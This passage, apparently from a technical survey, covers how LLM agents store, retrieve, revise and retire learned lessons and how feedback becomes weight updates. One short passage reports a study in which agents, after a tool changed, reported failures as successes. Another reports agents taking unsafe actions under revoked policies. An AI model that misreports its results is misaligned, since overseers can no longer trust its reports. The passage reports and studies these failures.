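ACE builds on Dynamic Cheatsheet and divides the work among three roles. A generator attempts the task and marks which playbook items were helpful or misleading. A reflector studies the attempt and draws lessons from it. A curator turns the lessons into short entries, which code merges into the playbook. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it was helpful or harmful, and the code uses embeddings to find and remove near-duplicates. In the main tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so the gains can't have come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one.

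| Design | What it stores | When it writes | Source of feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reflexion* | A few reflections | Between attempts | Reward from the environment | ALFWorld: up 22 points |
| *ExpeL* | General insights | After practice, before use | Attempts at training tasks | Better than agents without the experience |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Strategies and code in one text | After each task | The model's own assessment | AppWorld: 42.4% to 51.9%, in a test by Zhang and colleagues |
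| ACE | Separate items with counters | After each task, or in advance on training tasks | Results of running code, sometimes also correct answers | AppWorld: 42.4% to 59.5% |
| ReasoningBank | Titled strategies and warnings | After each task | A model's verdict | WebArena: 40.5% to 48.8% |

The results in the table come from different models and benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the five designs. Only ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet were tested on the same benchmark, AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. Their scores are averages of four success rates. ACE scored 59.5% after first building a playbook on training tasks. Without that step it scored 56.1%, which is the fairer comparison with Dynamic Cheatsheet's 51.9%.

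Ouyang and colleagues found gains with other models too. On WebArena, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 46.7% to 53.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0% to 57.4%. That benchmark's flawed tests may have distorted the scores, but they could not have affected the lessons, because the agent learned from a model's verdicts and never saw the test results. All these models are from 2025. Stronger models make fewer of the mistakes that the lessons correct, so they may gain less on the same tasks, but they would still have to learn facts specific to a service, such as its date format.

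A detailed memory doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues note that HotPotQA often needs only a brief instruction on how to search and combine evidence, and that the number puzzle Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule. They expect ACE to help most where tasks depend on specialised knowledge or complicated tools.

### Storing only beliefs that pass a test

ReasoningBank can store a lesson after a single attempt. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, a system developed mostly at Amazon, require more evidence before a lesson can influence the agent. They write each belief about the environment as a hypothesis of the form

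C ∧ A ⇒ Y,

which means that if condition C holds, doing A will produce the observable result Y. In the booking example, C is that the request goes to the hotel search, A is sending a date with the day first, and Y is a list of hotels. This hypothesis would be false if the hotel search returned an error. No result could contradict a lesson such as "be careful with dates".

Before the agent acts, the model predicts what will happen. If the prediction fails, or if the agent lacks a fact that would change its next move, the program forms one or more hypotheses. Evidence for a hypothesis has to come from later tasks or an experiment, not from the surprise that suggested it. Before an experiment, the program sets out which results would confirm or refute the hypothesis. A test is inconclusive if condition C didn't hold or the result was unclear.

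A hypothesis H becomes a usable rule when its support is varied enough:

Commit(H) ⇔ N_ep ≥ τ_ep and N_bind ≥ τ_bind and N_test ≥ τ_test.

Here N_ep is the number of distinct episodes that support the hypothesis, N_bind the number of distinct sets of objects, N_test the number of independent tests, and each τ a threshold. For rules that carry over between episodes, Wang and colleagues require at least two episodes and two sets of objects. At least one supporting observation must also be independent of any decision that the hypothesis influenced. This prevents an agent that succeeds by acting on a belief from treating that success as fresh proof.

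When a counterexample arrives, the program narrows the rule to the conditions that the remaining evidence covers. If too little evidence remains to meet the thresholds, the agent stops using the rule, but the program keeps the evidence in case more support turns up. The program retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support.

The language model stays frozen, and the model that proposes actions never reads the rules. Ordinary code applies the rules by correcting predictions, rejecting actions that will fail and joining rules into short plans. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to cool a mug. While handling bread, it had formed the rule that an object cools only if the agent is holding it and standing at the open fridge, and it had confirmed the rule with lettuce. It went to the fridge, cooled the mug and finished in ten steps. The same agent without learned rules tried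 to cool the mug from across the kitchen, was told that nothing happened, and did not finish the task within its limit of 50 steps.

The main comparisons are with the same agent without learned rules and with WorldEvolver, an earlier system that updates its stored events and facts when its predictions fail.

| Test | Model | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4 | 44.8% | 61.9% | 76.1% |
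| ScienceWorld, simulated school science | GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 65.6% | 71.1% |
| MiniGrid, a locked door with hidden rules | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 79.2% |
| Reactor Lab, standard version | GPT-5.4 | Not tested | 0% | 83.3% |

EvoBelief's clearest success is on Reactor Lab, where the agent has to work out how a crystal's measurable property determines a reactor's resonance frequency, then tune a new reactor to within 2 Hz. It can't retrieve the answer from a past case, because each reactor needs a new calculation. EvoBelief solved 10 of 12 standard instances and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the three other systems solved none. Its lead over WorldEvolver is less certain elsewhere. On ALFWorld, when both systems could also retrieve past events, GPT-5.4 scored 76.9% with EvoBelief and 72.4% with WorldEvolver, a difference that could easily be chance. On ScienceWorld, none of the four comparisons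 with WorldEvolver was statistically significant at the 5% level.

In MiniGrid, the key that opens the door changes from blue to green after episode 20, without warning. In one run, an experiment in episode 5 supported the rule that the blue key opens the door. The rule failed in the same episode because it didn't include whether the door was locked, and the program retired it. A more specific rule from episode 6 worked until the switch, then failed in episodes 21 and 22. The agent was succeeding again by episode 24 and confirmed a rule for the green key in episode 26.

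Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to find the source of its gain on MiniGrid. Without experiments, the success rate fell to 0.4%. With experiments but without carrying out the plans based on its rules, the agent still solved 57.1% of episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full system on the same layouts. Much of the gain therefore came from the experiments, which often completed most of the task along the way.

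Removing the requirement for independent confirmation made almost no difference (68.3% against 69.6%). MiniGrid is deterministic, so one observation is as informative as ten. Confirmation should be more useful with a real service, which may reject a correct request because of a timeout, but these experiments don't test that. Wang and colleagues say such settings would need statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

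The method also takes more work to set up than a file of notes. Each benchmark has its own code for turning observations into hypotheses, running tests and applying rules. A builder using EvoBelief with a booking service would have to write this code for the service's requests and replies. In return, the agent couldn't overlook or misread a rule the way it might overlook or misread a note in its prompt.

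### Writing during work and reviewing between sessions

An agent that writes notes as it works can use a lesson immediately, perhaps on the next request. But it writes each note after seeing only one episode, so it may record the same lesson several times in different words, or write a new note without noticing that it contradicts an old one. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how the memories of the company's hosted agents accumulate duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries over many sessions.

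Anthropic's remedy is an offline review called dreaming, which it introduced as a research preview in May 2026. A developer selects one memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions, chooses a model to review them, and can add instructions about what to focus on. The model reads a copy of the store alongside the session transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across sessions. This usually takes a few minutes to a few hours. The developer can inspect the new store and attach it to future sessions or delete it.

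By default, the review leaves the original store unchanged, so a bad review does no harm if someone catches it. A developer can give up this protection with a setting, listed in Anthropic's reference for programmers, that writes the result directly into the original store. The instructions can set priorities for the review, but they generally can't change a particular sentence, so the developer has to edit it separately.

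A review of many sessions can find patterns that no single session reveals. If five agents each lost time to the same date error, the review can combine their experience into one entry that all of them will load. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, when its agents used dreaming. The announcement omits the starting rate and the number of tasks, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the result.

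Replacing a contradicted entry with the latest value is right when a fact has changed, but not when two facts apply under different conditions. In the booking example, the latest value is "month first", from the car search, so following the rule would overwrite the correct format for hotels. To avoid this, the model has to find in the transcripts that the requests went to different searches, which is a reason to include the original sessions in the review as well as the notes.

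There is some evidence that going over the same material more than once helps. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACE on its training tasks several times, its AppWorld score rose from 56.8% to 59.4%. But ACE attempted the tasks again on each pass, so it could test whether its revised advice worked. Dreaming only rereads old transcripts, so when it finds a contradiction, it can't send a request to the booking service to resolve it.

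The two approaches work well together. An agent can write down a specific fact immediately, since the next task may need it, and leave general lessons to a later review that can compare several episodes. The cost of reviews rises in proportion to the number and length of the sessions, so a builder has to decide how often they are worthwhile.

### When the model has to grade itself

Many tasks provide no outside feedback on whether the agent succeeded. A user may read a report without saying whether it was correct, and a service may return plausible results for the wrong request. For the agent to learn from such an attempt, the model has to judge whether it succeeded.

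In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this depended heavily on the task. On AppWorld, learning from training tasks raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when ACE received the correct answers and to 57.2% when it did not. Without the answers, the agent could still see whether its code ran, which was nearly as useful.

On FiNER, a model has to assign terms in financial documents to one of 139 categories, and the task gives no sign of whether it chose correctly. When the methods received the correct answer after each question, accuracy rose from 70.7% with no memory to 76.7% with ACE and 74.2% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. Without the answers, it fell to 67.3% with ACE and 68.3% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. On Formula, a set of financial calculations, Dynamic Cheatsheet also lowered accuracy without the answers, but ACE raised it from 67.5% to 78.5%. One possible reason is that the model can check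 more about a calculation, such as whether the steps are consistent, than about a choice of category.

ReasoningBank relies on self-grading throughout and still improves results. Ouyang and colleagues compared the verdicts of its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the true outcomes on WebArena's shopping tasks and found them correct 72.7% of the time. To test how much these errors mattered, they replaced the judge's labels with the true ones and flipped a share of them at random. Success rates were similar when 70% to 90% of the labels were correct, and highest when all of them were.

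Random errors are easier to tolerate than repeated ones. Suppose a lesson has a 50% chance of being right, and each verdict is correct evidence about it 72.7% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one favourable verdict raises the probability to 73%, two raise it to 88% and three to 95%. This works only if the errors are independent. If the judge always accepts a booking page that looks complete, even when the date is wrong, the third verdict adds nothing to the first. The test with random flips can't detect this weakness. However, the actual judge may well have made some errors of this kind, and the method still produced a gain.

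Li and colleagues' agents rarely noticed silent failures, which are a likely source of repeated errors. A model that misses such a failure while working will probably miss it again when it grades the same transcript, and may then store the faulty request as a strategy that works.

A separate grader can help. Anthropic offers a feature called outcomes, in which a developer describes what a good result should contain and a second model checks the work in its own context window. The grader doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence it. In Anthropic's tests, outcomes raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop. The gain came from the agent correcting its work on the current task, so it doesn't show that the same feedback would produce better lessons.

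A separate grader still can't supply a fact that is missing from both the transcript and its own instructions. If neither contains the service's date format, the grader can't detect that "05/06/2027" meant the wrong month. EvoBelief would treat such a result as inconclusive and store no rule. A builder using ordinary notes can mark the lesson as unconfirmed and have the agent test it the next time a request includes a date after the 12th.

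## Retrieving stored beliefs and retiring those that are out of date

Once a memory outgrows the context window, the program has to pick a few entries for each task, usually by comparing embeddings. The search may return an entry that has become false. Removing that entry may leave behind others that were based on it.

### How a search picks entries

Programs usually compare the embedding q of a question with the embedding d of a stored entry by cosine similarity,

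cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|),

where q · d is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in q. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program sorts the entries by score and loads the top k into the context.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent, "Can I get a refund on shoes I bought 20 days ago?" Three made-up numbers per embedding are enough to show the calculation, though real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands.

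| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The question | (3, 4, 0) | |
| Old rule: "Customers can get a refund within 30 days of buying an item" | (4, 3, 0) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| New rule: "After 14 days, offer store credit only" | (2, 2, 1) | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| "Standard delivery takes three to five days" | (0, 3, 4) | 12/25 = 0.48 |

If k is 1, the agent sees only the old rule and promises a refund. If k is 2, it sees both rules, with the old one first. The old rule scores higher because its wording is closer to the question. The formula doesn't account for an entry's age or whether it is still true.

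Real memory systems can rank an outdated policy above its replacement. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five systems a revoked policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question and had a model choose an action. In one of the nine scenarios, the revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software release. Two of the systems, Graphiti and Mem0, returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first in every scenario. Graphiti stores facts with the dates when they were valid. Mem0 is a widely used memory layer, and the researchers had switched off its filter for expired records. They attribute the ranking to the revoked policies' more absolute wording, so revoked policies that are worded differently might not rank first as consistently.

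Across nine models, the agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Rates ranged from 15% to 60%, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%. Telling the models to disregard superseded facts lowered the overall rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the context showed which policy was superseded. The rate fell to zero when, before the agent saw the records, the program removed those marked as revoked.

Loading more entries makes it more likely that the new rule is included, but the old one can still cause errors. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 74 questions whose answers had changed. They gave the models four numbered facts for each question and told them that higher numbers were newer. When the facts were the current answer and three unrelated statements, both models answered every question correctly. When the outdated answer replaced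 one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.

These models are small, and the test was especially hard because the updates often contradicted real-world knowledge. The outdated facts often matched it, such as that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. Some of the errors may therefore come from what the models learned in training. With any model, a builder can avoid the problem by keeping outdated entries out of the context.

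### Learning from similar episodes

Retrieval can change an agent's behaviour without adding any text to its prompt. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes JitRL, which uses past episodes to adjust the probability of each action while the model's weights stay frozen. After an episode, a model scores how much each step contributed to the result. For each step, the program stores the state, the action and the return G, which is the sum of that step's score and all later scores, with later scores counting for less.

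When the agent reaches a new state s, the program retrieves the k most similar stored states and computes three quantities:

V(s) = the average return over all k neighbours,

Q(s, a) = the average return over the neighbours in which the agent took action a,

Â(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The last quantity, called the advantage, estimates how much better an action is than the average in similar situations. The program adds it to the model's logit z, the score that determines the action's probability:

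z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β × Â(s, a).

The constant β sets how strongly experience can override the model's original probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that this formula gives the best possible trade-off between a high expected advantage and a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from those probabilities, with the divergence weighted by 1/β. The optimal policy multiplies each original probability by exp(βÂ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into the addition above.

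In one task, the agent had to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The model gave "Catalog" a score of 0.90 and "Marketing" 0.70, but the reviews were under Marketing. Using past episodes, the program changed the scores to 0.40 and 1.40. If these were the only two options, the probability of clicking Marketing would rise from 45% to 73%. An action the agent has never tried in a similar state has no average return, so the program sometimes assigns it a value slightly above V(s) to encourage the agent to try it.

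On WebArena, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted each task five times in a row. On the fifth attempt, it succeeded in 51.4% of tasks with JitRL, 43.0% with transcripts of past episodes in its context, and 36.3% with no memory. In the text adventure *Zork I*, the agent with JitRL scored 69 points in its fiftieth game, compared with 10 without learning. The WebArena experiments cost about $290 with JitRL, compared with $200 without memory and an estimated $9,900 to train WebRL, a method that changes the model's weights. JitRL also outscored WebRL on a held-out set of tasks, 60.0% to 46.1%, but the two used different models.

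Most of the improvement came from the retrieved experience. On the administration site, average success was 39.5% with no memory and 48.4% when the program put the retrieved experience into the prompt. Using that same experience to adjust the logits instead raised success to 52.3%. Repeated tasks also helped, since the most similar past episode was often a previous attempt at the same task. When the agent could retrieve only memories of other tasks, its gain over no memory ranged from 1.5 points on a software-development site to 18.6 on a discussion forum.

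JitRL can't introduce an action that the model would never propose, and mistakes in scoring the steps carry over into the averages. The averages also give old and new episodes equal weight. An action that has worked nine times with a return of 1 still averages 0.9 after its first failure. If the shop moved its reviews to another page, the memory could keep steering the agent to the old page for some time.

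### Retrieving earlier discoveries

Retrieval works better when the stored facts stay true. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) studies AutoDiscovery, a program in which a model proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them by running code. To measure belief in a hypothesis, the program samples several answers from a model, scores each from 0 ("definitely false") to 1 ("definitely true"), and averages the scores. It counts a result as a surprise if the average changes by at least 0.3 after the test.

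The original program measured the first belief without showing the model any earlier results, so it could count the same discovery as a surprise several times. Agarwal and colleagues compared three ways of supplying those results to GPT-5-mini, in runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets. Without earlier results, the program counted 85.1 surprises on average.

| What the model received | Surprises avoided |
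|---|---|
| The 25 earlier results with the most similar embeddings | 31.8 |
| All earlier results | 28.2 |
| Results selected and combined by Mem0 | 23.5 |

In longer runs of 800 hypotheses, supplying all earlier results also used 8.45 times as many tokens as retrieving 25. The comparison measures how well earlier results predicted the model's own later belief, which could be wrong. Retrieval also created some new surprises, equal to 16% of the original number, where the earlier results were misleading. Human experts gave the approach some independent support, judging earlier discoveries informative about 29.5% of the neuroscience hypotheses and 25% of the social science hypotheses that the original program had classified as surprising.

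Every stored result in a run came from the same unchanging dataset, so the store never held both an old fact and its replacement. The experiment therefore shows that searching by similarity can find relevant evidence, but it did not test whether such a search can distinguish current evidence from outdated evidence.

Better beliefs alone didn't improve the search either. When the researchers rewarded AutoDiscovery for surprises measured against the updated beliefs, it found almost the same number of genuine surprises as before. The number rose by about 31% after they changed how it chose hypotheses, discarding those that earlier results already explained, removing near-duplicates and favouring unfamiliar topics.

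### What to do with the old entry

When a new fact contradicts a stored one, a program has four main options.

| Policy | What happens to the old refund rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Append | It stays in the store beside the new rule | A search returns the old rule |
| Overwrite | The new rule replaces it | The history is gone, even if the new rule was a mistake |
| Revoke | The program excludes it from ordinary searches but keeps it with its evidence | The program may fail to recognise the conflict |
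| Decay | Its search score falls as it ages | Old entries that are still true fade too |

Overwriting has to change the embedding as well as the text, or the search will keep ranking the new rule by the old wording. *Uni-Mem* (2026) includes an update tool that replaces both while keeping the record's identifier. Overwriting is simple and keeps the store small, but *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated fact can still be useful as history. If a customer disputes a purchase made before the refund rule changed, the agent needs the old rule, and revocation keeps it available.

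A simple form of decay multiplies an entry's similarity by 2^(−t/h), where t is the entry's age and h is the time its score takes to halve. With h set to 180 days, the score of a 180-day-old refund rule falls from 0.96 to 0.48, below the new rule's 0.93. But a two-year-old warranty rule that still applies would keep only about a sixteenth of its score. Decay suits facts that expire at a fairly predictable rate, such as prices.

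Decay may also help with beliefs that prevent their own correction. *Belief Memory* (2026), which scores entries by similarity and age, gives the example of a stored note that a service failed. An agent that reads the note avoids the service and never finds out that it is working again. BeliefMem also stores rival conclusions, which gives the agent a reason to retry the service.

A memory product may not follow its documented policy. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from conversations and decide how each one should change the store. According to Shen and colleagues, *Mem0* (2025) specifies that the system deletes a contradicted memory. However, the version they tested kept a policy stored with an expiry date and hid it from searches by default. When they supplied ordinary text saying that the policy had changed, in all nine scenarios Mem0 stored both policies and marked neither as revoked.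 Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in four scenarios, and Zep, which uses the same engine, did so in six.

A filter can't exclude an outdated record that nobody has marked as outdated. A builder can check whether the memory system marks such records by telling it in plain language that a rule has changed, then searching for the rule and inspecting the results.

### Dropping a belief before its replacement is known

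Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give each stored belief a key and a value. The key identifies the subject, such as "refund period", and the value is the claim, such as "30 days". Two entries conflict if they have the same key and incompatible values. For each entry, the program counts the observations that support it, s, and those that contradict it, f. As with the coin of unknown bias, it estimates the probability that the entry still holds as

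q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The program revokes an entry when q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This test alone would be slow, since an entry with ten supporting observations would be revoked only after 25 contradictions. TEPA therefore also revokes an entry if its recent success rate, based on at least three outcomes, is below 0.34. Revoked entries move to an archive and can return if later evidence supports them.

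In the main experiment, a simulated agent had to choose a tool, and the tool that worked changed without warning. Zhou and colleagues ran it with 50 random seeds, each with 160 tasks in four phases. These were the success rates in the phase after the full reversal:

| Memory policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Append-only | 0.210 |
| Last write wins (overwrite) | 0.210 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Clear the memory after a detected failure | 0.796 |
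| TEPA | 0.950 |

The agent did worse with an outdated memory than with no memory. Overwriting old entries did no better than appending new ones because, in this experiment, overwriting stored only successful actions. The agent kept choosing the old tool and failing, so it rarely had a success to replace the old entry with. TEPA removed the entry based on the failures alone. On a benchmark where each new fact is stated directly, overwriting and TEPA both scored 0.890, compared with 0.583 for append-only memory. Revocation is therefore most useful when an agent learns that a belief is wrong before it learns the correct one.

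The reversal experiment leaves out much of what makes revision hard for an LLM agent. Fixed rules rather than a language model chose the actions, so nothing could misread a correct entry or question a doubtful one. The program also received a suitable key for every observation. In the earlier booking example, a suitable key would have to include the type of search. If the key were only "date format", the car search's month-first rule would appear to contradict the hotel search's day-first rule, although both are correct. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's success rate fell to 0.777.

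TEPA also did badly on questions that require several facts, scoring 0.040 against 0.080 for append-only memory. In a test where user preferences changed, a version of TEPA that tried out new entries before using them had an overall success rate of 0.910, which was not measurably better than having no memory. It avoided the harm of outdated preferences, but the feedback in each session was already enough to answer well without memory.

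*Experience Rot* (2026) found a similar failure in six language models. After using a tool successfully, agents stopped checking its results. When the tool changed silently, they repeated the old usage and reported failures as successes. If the documentation was incomplete, experienced agents did worse than agents with no experience. Checking the stored result reliably exposed the problem but required extra model calls. Version labels and pointers to the documentation did not reliably expose it. The services were small and synthetic, and each change affected one detail. Still, the result shows that a program that revokes beliefs by counting failures can't work if the agent records those failures as successes.

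### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

Suppose the support agent had written a plan to refund three customers and a standard reply promising refunds within 30 days before the refund rule changed. Correcting the rule does not change either one. A later search for "refund reply" may return the old reply, which contains no sign that the rule has changed.

Sometimes new information makes a stored belief false without mentioning it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. An assistant asked to plan the user's commute should rule out cycling. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios of this kind and tested systems including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best system answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

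Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, studied the problem in agents that publish software and data. In one case, an agent checked a library, the AI model it used, and the security key used to sign the model. All three passed, and the agent stored the verdicts. Much later, the user mentioned that the key had been revoked, then asked the agent to publish the library. A search for the library returned a passing verdict that had been true when the agent wrote it but no longer was.

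An agent with an ordinary fact memory published 62% of the objects that had failed because of a dependency. A better model wouldn't solve this when the search returns nothing about the key, because the context would be the same if the key were still valid. The agent would have to verify the library again, which the memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues propose Tether, a method that adds a list of dependencies to each verdict when it is written, while the relevant facts are still in view. Before the agent reads a verdict, ordinary code follows the links through the whole store. If anything the verdict depends on has failed or has a newer version, the code changes "passed" to "unknown", which prompts the agent to check again. The agent published 0.3% of such objects with Tether, compared with 42% with Mem0. Tether also required 37% fewer checks than verifying everything.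 Discarding every verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but required 32% more checks.

The result depends on recording the links correctly. With Tether, the share of failing objects that the agent published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1% when the user described the dependencies in different sessions from the verdicts. Weaker models also missed more links.

### Repairing what depended on a false belief

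Deleting everything connected to a false belief is safe, but it can destroy useful work. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, calculate the difference for a plan covering three projects. The first needs a completed implementation, the second needs a valid audit receipt, and the third needs both. The implementation and the receipt each exist with probability 1/2, independently of each other. A wrong decision incurs a loss of 1/4 on either of the first two projects and 1/2 on the third.

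Suppose the agent learns that any audit receipt is invalid. If it keeps its old plan, it makes a mistake on the second project half the time and on the third a quarter of the time, for an expected loss of 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. If it changes only the receipt and the decisions that depend on it, the loss is zero. If it also resets the first project, it needlessly repeats finished work half the time, for a loss of 1/8. Resetting everything is therefore better than keeping the old plan, but worse than changing only what depends on the receipt.

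*MemoRepair* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extends targeted repair to summaries, saved results and learned procedures. The program first withdraws everything derived from the false entry, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence. It restores a rebuilt entry only if the entry passes a check and everything it depends on is also sound. Mem0 and five other memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries in use. MemoRepair left none, which its design guarantees if the program has a complete record of what each entry came from. The experiments supplied that record, but an ordinary agent may not have one.

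The repairs were less successful. On a tool-use benchmark, MemoRepair restored between 22% and 45% of the entries it considered repairable, so most of them stayed withdrawn. Trying every possible repair restored only slightly more, between 25% and 49%, and used at least 50% more resources.

A narrow repair can also let the original failure return. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that keeps entries with independent support and recomputes only what the corrected answer needs. The method recovered more answers and cost less than having a language model judge what to repair. But when the agent used the repaired store again, the original failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% after the language model's broader repair.

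### Rebuilding a belief or reading the evidence again

Detecting that a belief is out of date doesn't guarantee that the agent can work out the right one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measure these abilities separately. One of their examples is a list of "important contacts", which a model derives from a calendar using the user's own definition, such as people with at least a certain number of meetings in a recent period. If the user changes the definition, the list becomes wrong although no calendar entry has changed. The share of changed beliefs that the agent gets right is

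(1 − m) × r + m × a,

where m is the share of changes that the memory program misses, r is the accuracy of the beliefs it rebuilds, and a is the accuracy of those it leaves alone.

After a change of definition, a program that detected none of the changes got 7.5% of the affected values right. A program that detected nearly all of them and had the model recalculate each value got 6.7% right. The scores are similar, but the first program failed at detection and the second at recalculation, so they need different fixes. Across a wider range of changes, four open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters recalculated at most 25% of the affected values correctly, while exact code got at least 91% right. Having the model write a program for the calculation closed most of that gap. A Claude model that could see all the relevant records was also nearly as accurate as exact code.

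An agent can avoid repairing stored conclusions by storing none and reading the current evidence each time. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared the two approaches on hospital records, where agents had to list a patient's medications after someone withdrew or replaced a document. On short records, repairing only the affected entries used 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding the whole memory. But when the tokens for creating and using the memory were included, every memory method used at least twice as many tokens as rereading the records.

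Chu also lengthened the records to about 10,000 tokens by adding irrelevant documents. Memory then took 2 to 14 uses to become cheaper than reading everything, and reading only the relevant documents was still cheaper than both. Storing conclusions is therefore easiest to justify when the evidence is long, the agent uses the conclusions often, and it can't easily tell which documents matter. In the refund example, the shop's policy page is short, so the agent should probably store a link to the page and read it before answering.

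### When the memory changes but the behaviour doesn't

An agent can have a correct entry in its context and still not use it. In Chu's experiments, two 7-billion-parameter models had to include a changed dose in a medication list. They included it for all 13 patients when they read the records directly, but for only 8 or 9 when they used a repaired memory, although the new dose was in their context every time. Most of the missing medications had also been missing from the list before the change, so the models may have been copying long lists poorly rather than relying on the old dose. The study was small, and its main tests found no statistically significant difference.

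Chao and colleagues found the same gap with larger models. They tested each change in three ways. For the user with the broken leg, they asked whether the user still cycles to work, requested a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day", and requested a commute plan without mentioning cycling or the injury. Systems often retrieved the newer information but did not act on it, and they often accepted an outdated assumption in the question.

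An outdated belief can also influence part of an answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes an agent whose user used to be interested in Pacific Island texts and rhythms and now wanted to study Indian classical music theory. The agent recommended suitable resources but still connected them to the old interest. A test that checked only whether the recommendations were about Indian music would have counted this as a successful update.

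## Updating the model's weights from feedback in use

An agent can also store a lesson by updating the model's weights through training. The lesson then applies to every request and takes up no room in the context window, but it is harder to inspect or correct than a note, and the training can damage unrelated abilities.

### From feedback to a weight change

Training consists of many small corrections. The program computes a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to the desired output. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

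new θ = θ − η × ∇L(θ).

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. There are three main ways to turn feedback into a loss. In the formulas below, π(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability the model gives token y_t after the input x and the tokens it has already written, y_<t.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the successful episodes and trains the model to reproduce the actions in them. Its loss is

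L = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t).

In the hotel search that requires the day first, if the model gives a probability of 20% to starting the date with the day, that token adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61 to the loss. At 90%, it would add only 0.11. With this method, the model learns nothing from failed episodes and is trained to copy everything in the successful ones, including any pointless steps.

Reinforcement learning can use the failures too. The program gives each attempt a reward r and subtracts a baseline b, the reward it expected. The difference is the advantage, A = r − b, and a basic version of the loss is

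L = −A × Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t).

If half of all requests succeed, a success (r = 1) has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure (r = 0) has −0.5. This basic version gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so training on a failed attempt can also discourage its good steps.

Distillation starts from a written note and trains the model to act without the note as it acted with it. The model plays two roles. As the teacher, it has the note n in its context, for example "write dates with the day first". As the student, it doesn't. The student writes a response, and the program compares the two sets of probabilities at every token:

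L = Σ_t KL(π_student(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, n, y_<t)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the student's probabilities as p and the teacher's as q. Suppose the teacher puts the day first in a date 95% of the time and the student does so 20% of the time, and both otherwise put the month first. The divergence at that token is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.95) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.05) = 1.91. The divergence falls to 0.02 when the student reaches 90%. Tokens that the note doesn't affect add almost nothing, so most of the correction goes to the date. Training transfers a false note as effectively as a true one.

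### Training an adapter instead of the whole model

Most of a model's weights are arranged in large matrices. One matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes this matrix, W, and trains two narrow ones, P and Q, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + P × Q.

At rank 16, P is 4,096 by 16 and Q is 16 by 4,096. Each has 65,536 numbers, so the program trains 131,072 in total, or about 0.8% of the original. The pair, called an adapter, needs much less memory to train than the full matrix. A program can store it as a separate file and load or remove it without changing W. A builder could train one adapter per customer, although serving many of them adds cost.

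An adapter has few adjustable numbers, but it can change every entry of W because the product P × Q is also a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Training on date formats could therefore affect how the model answers questions about history.

### Catastrophic forgetting and how to measure it

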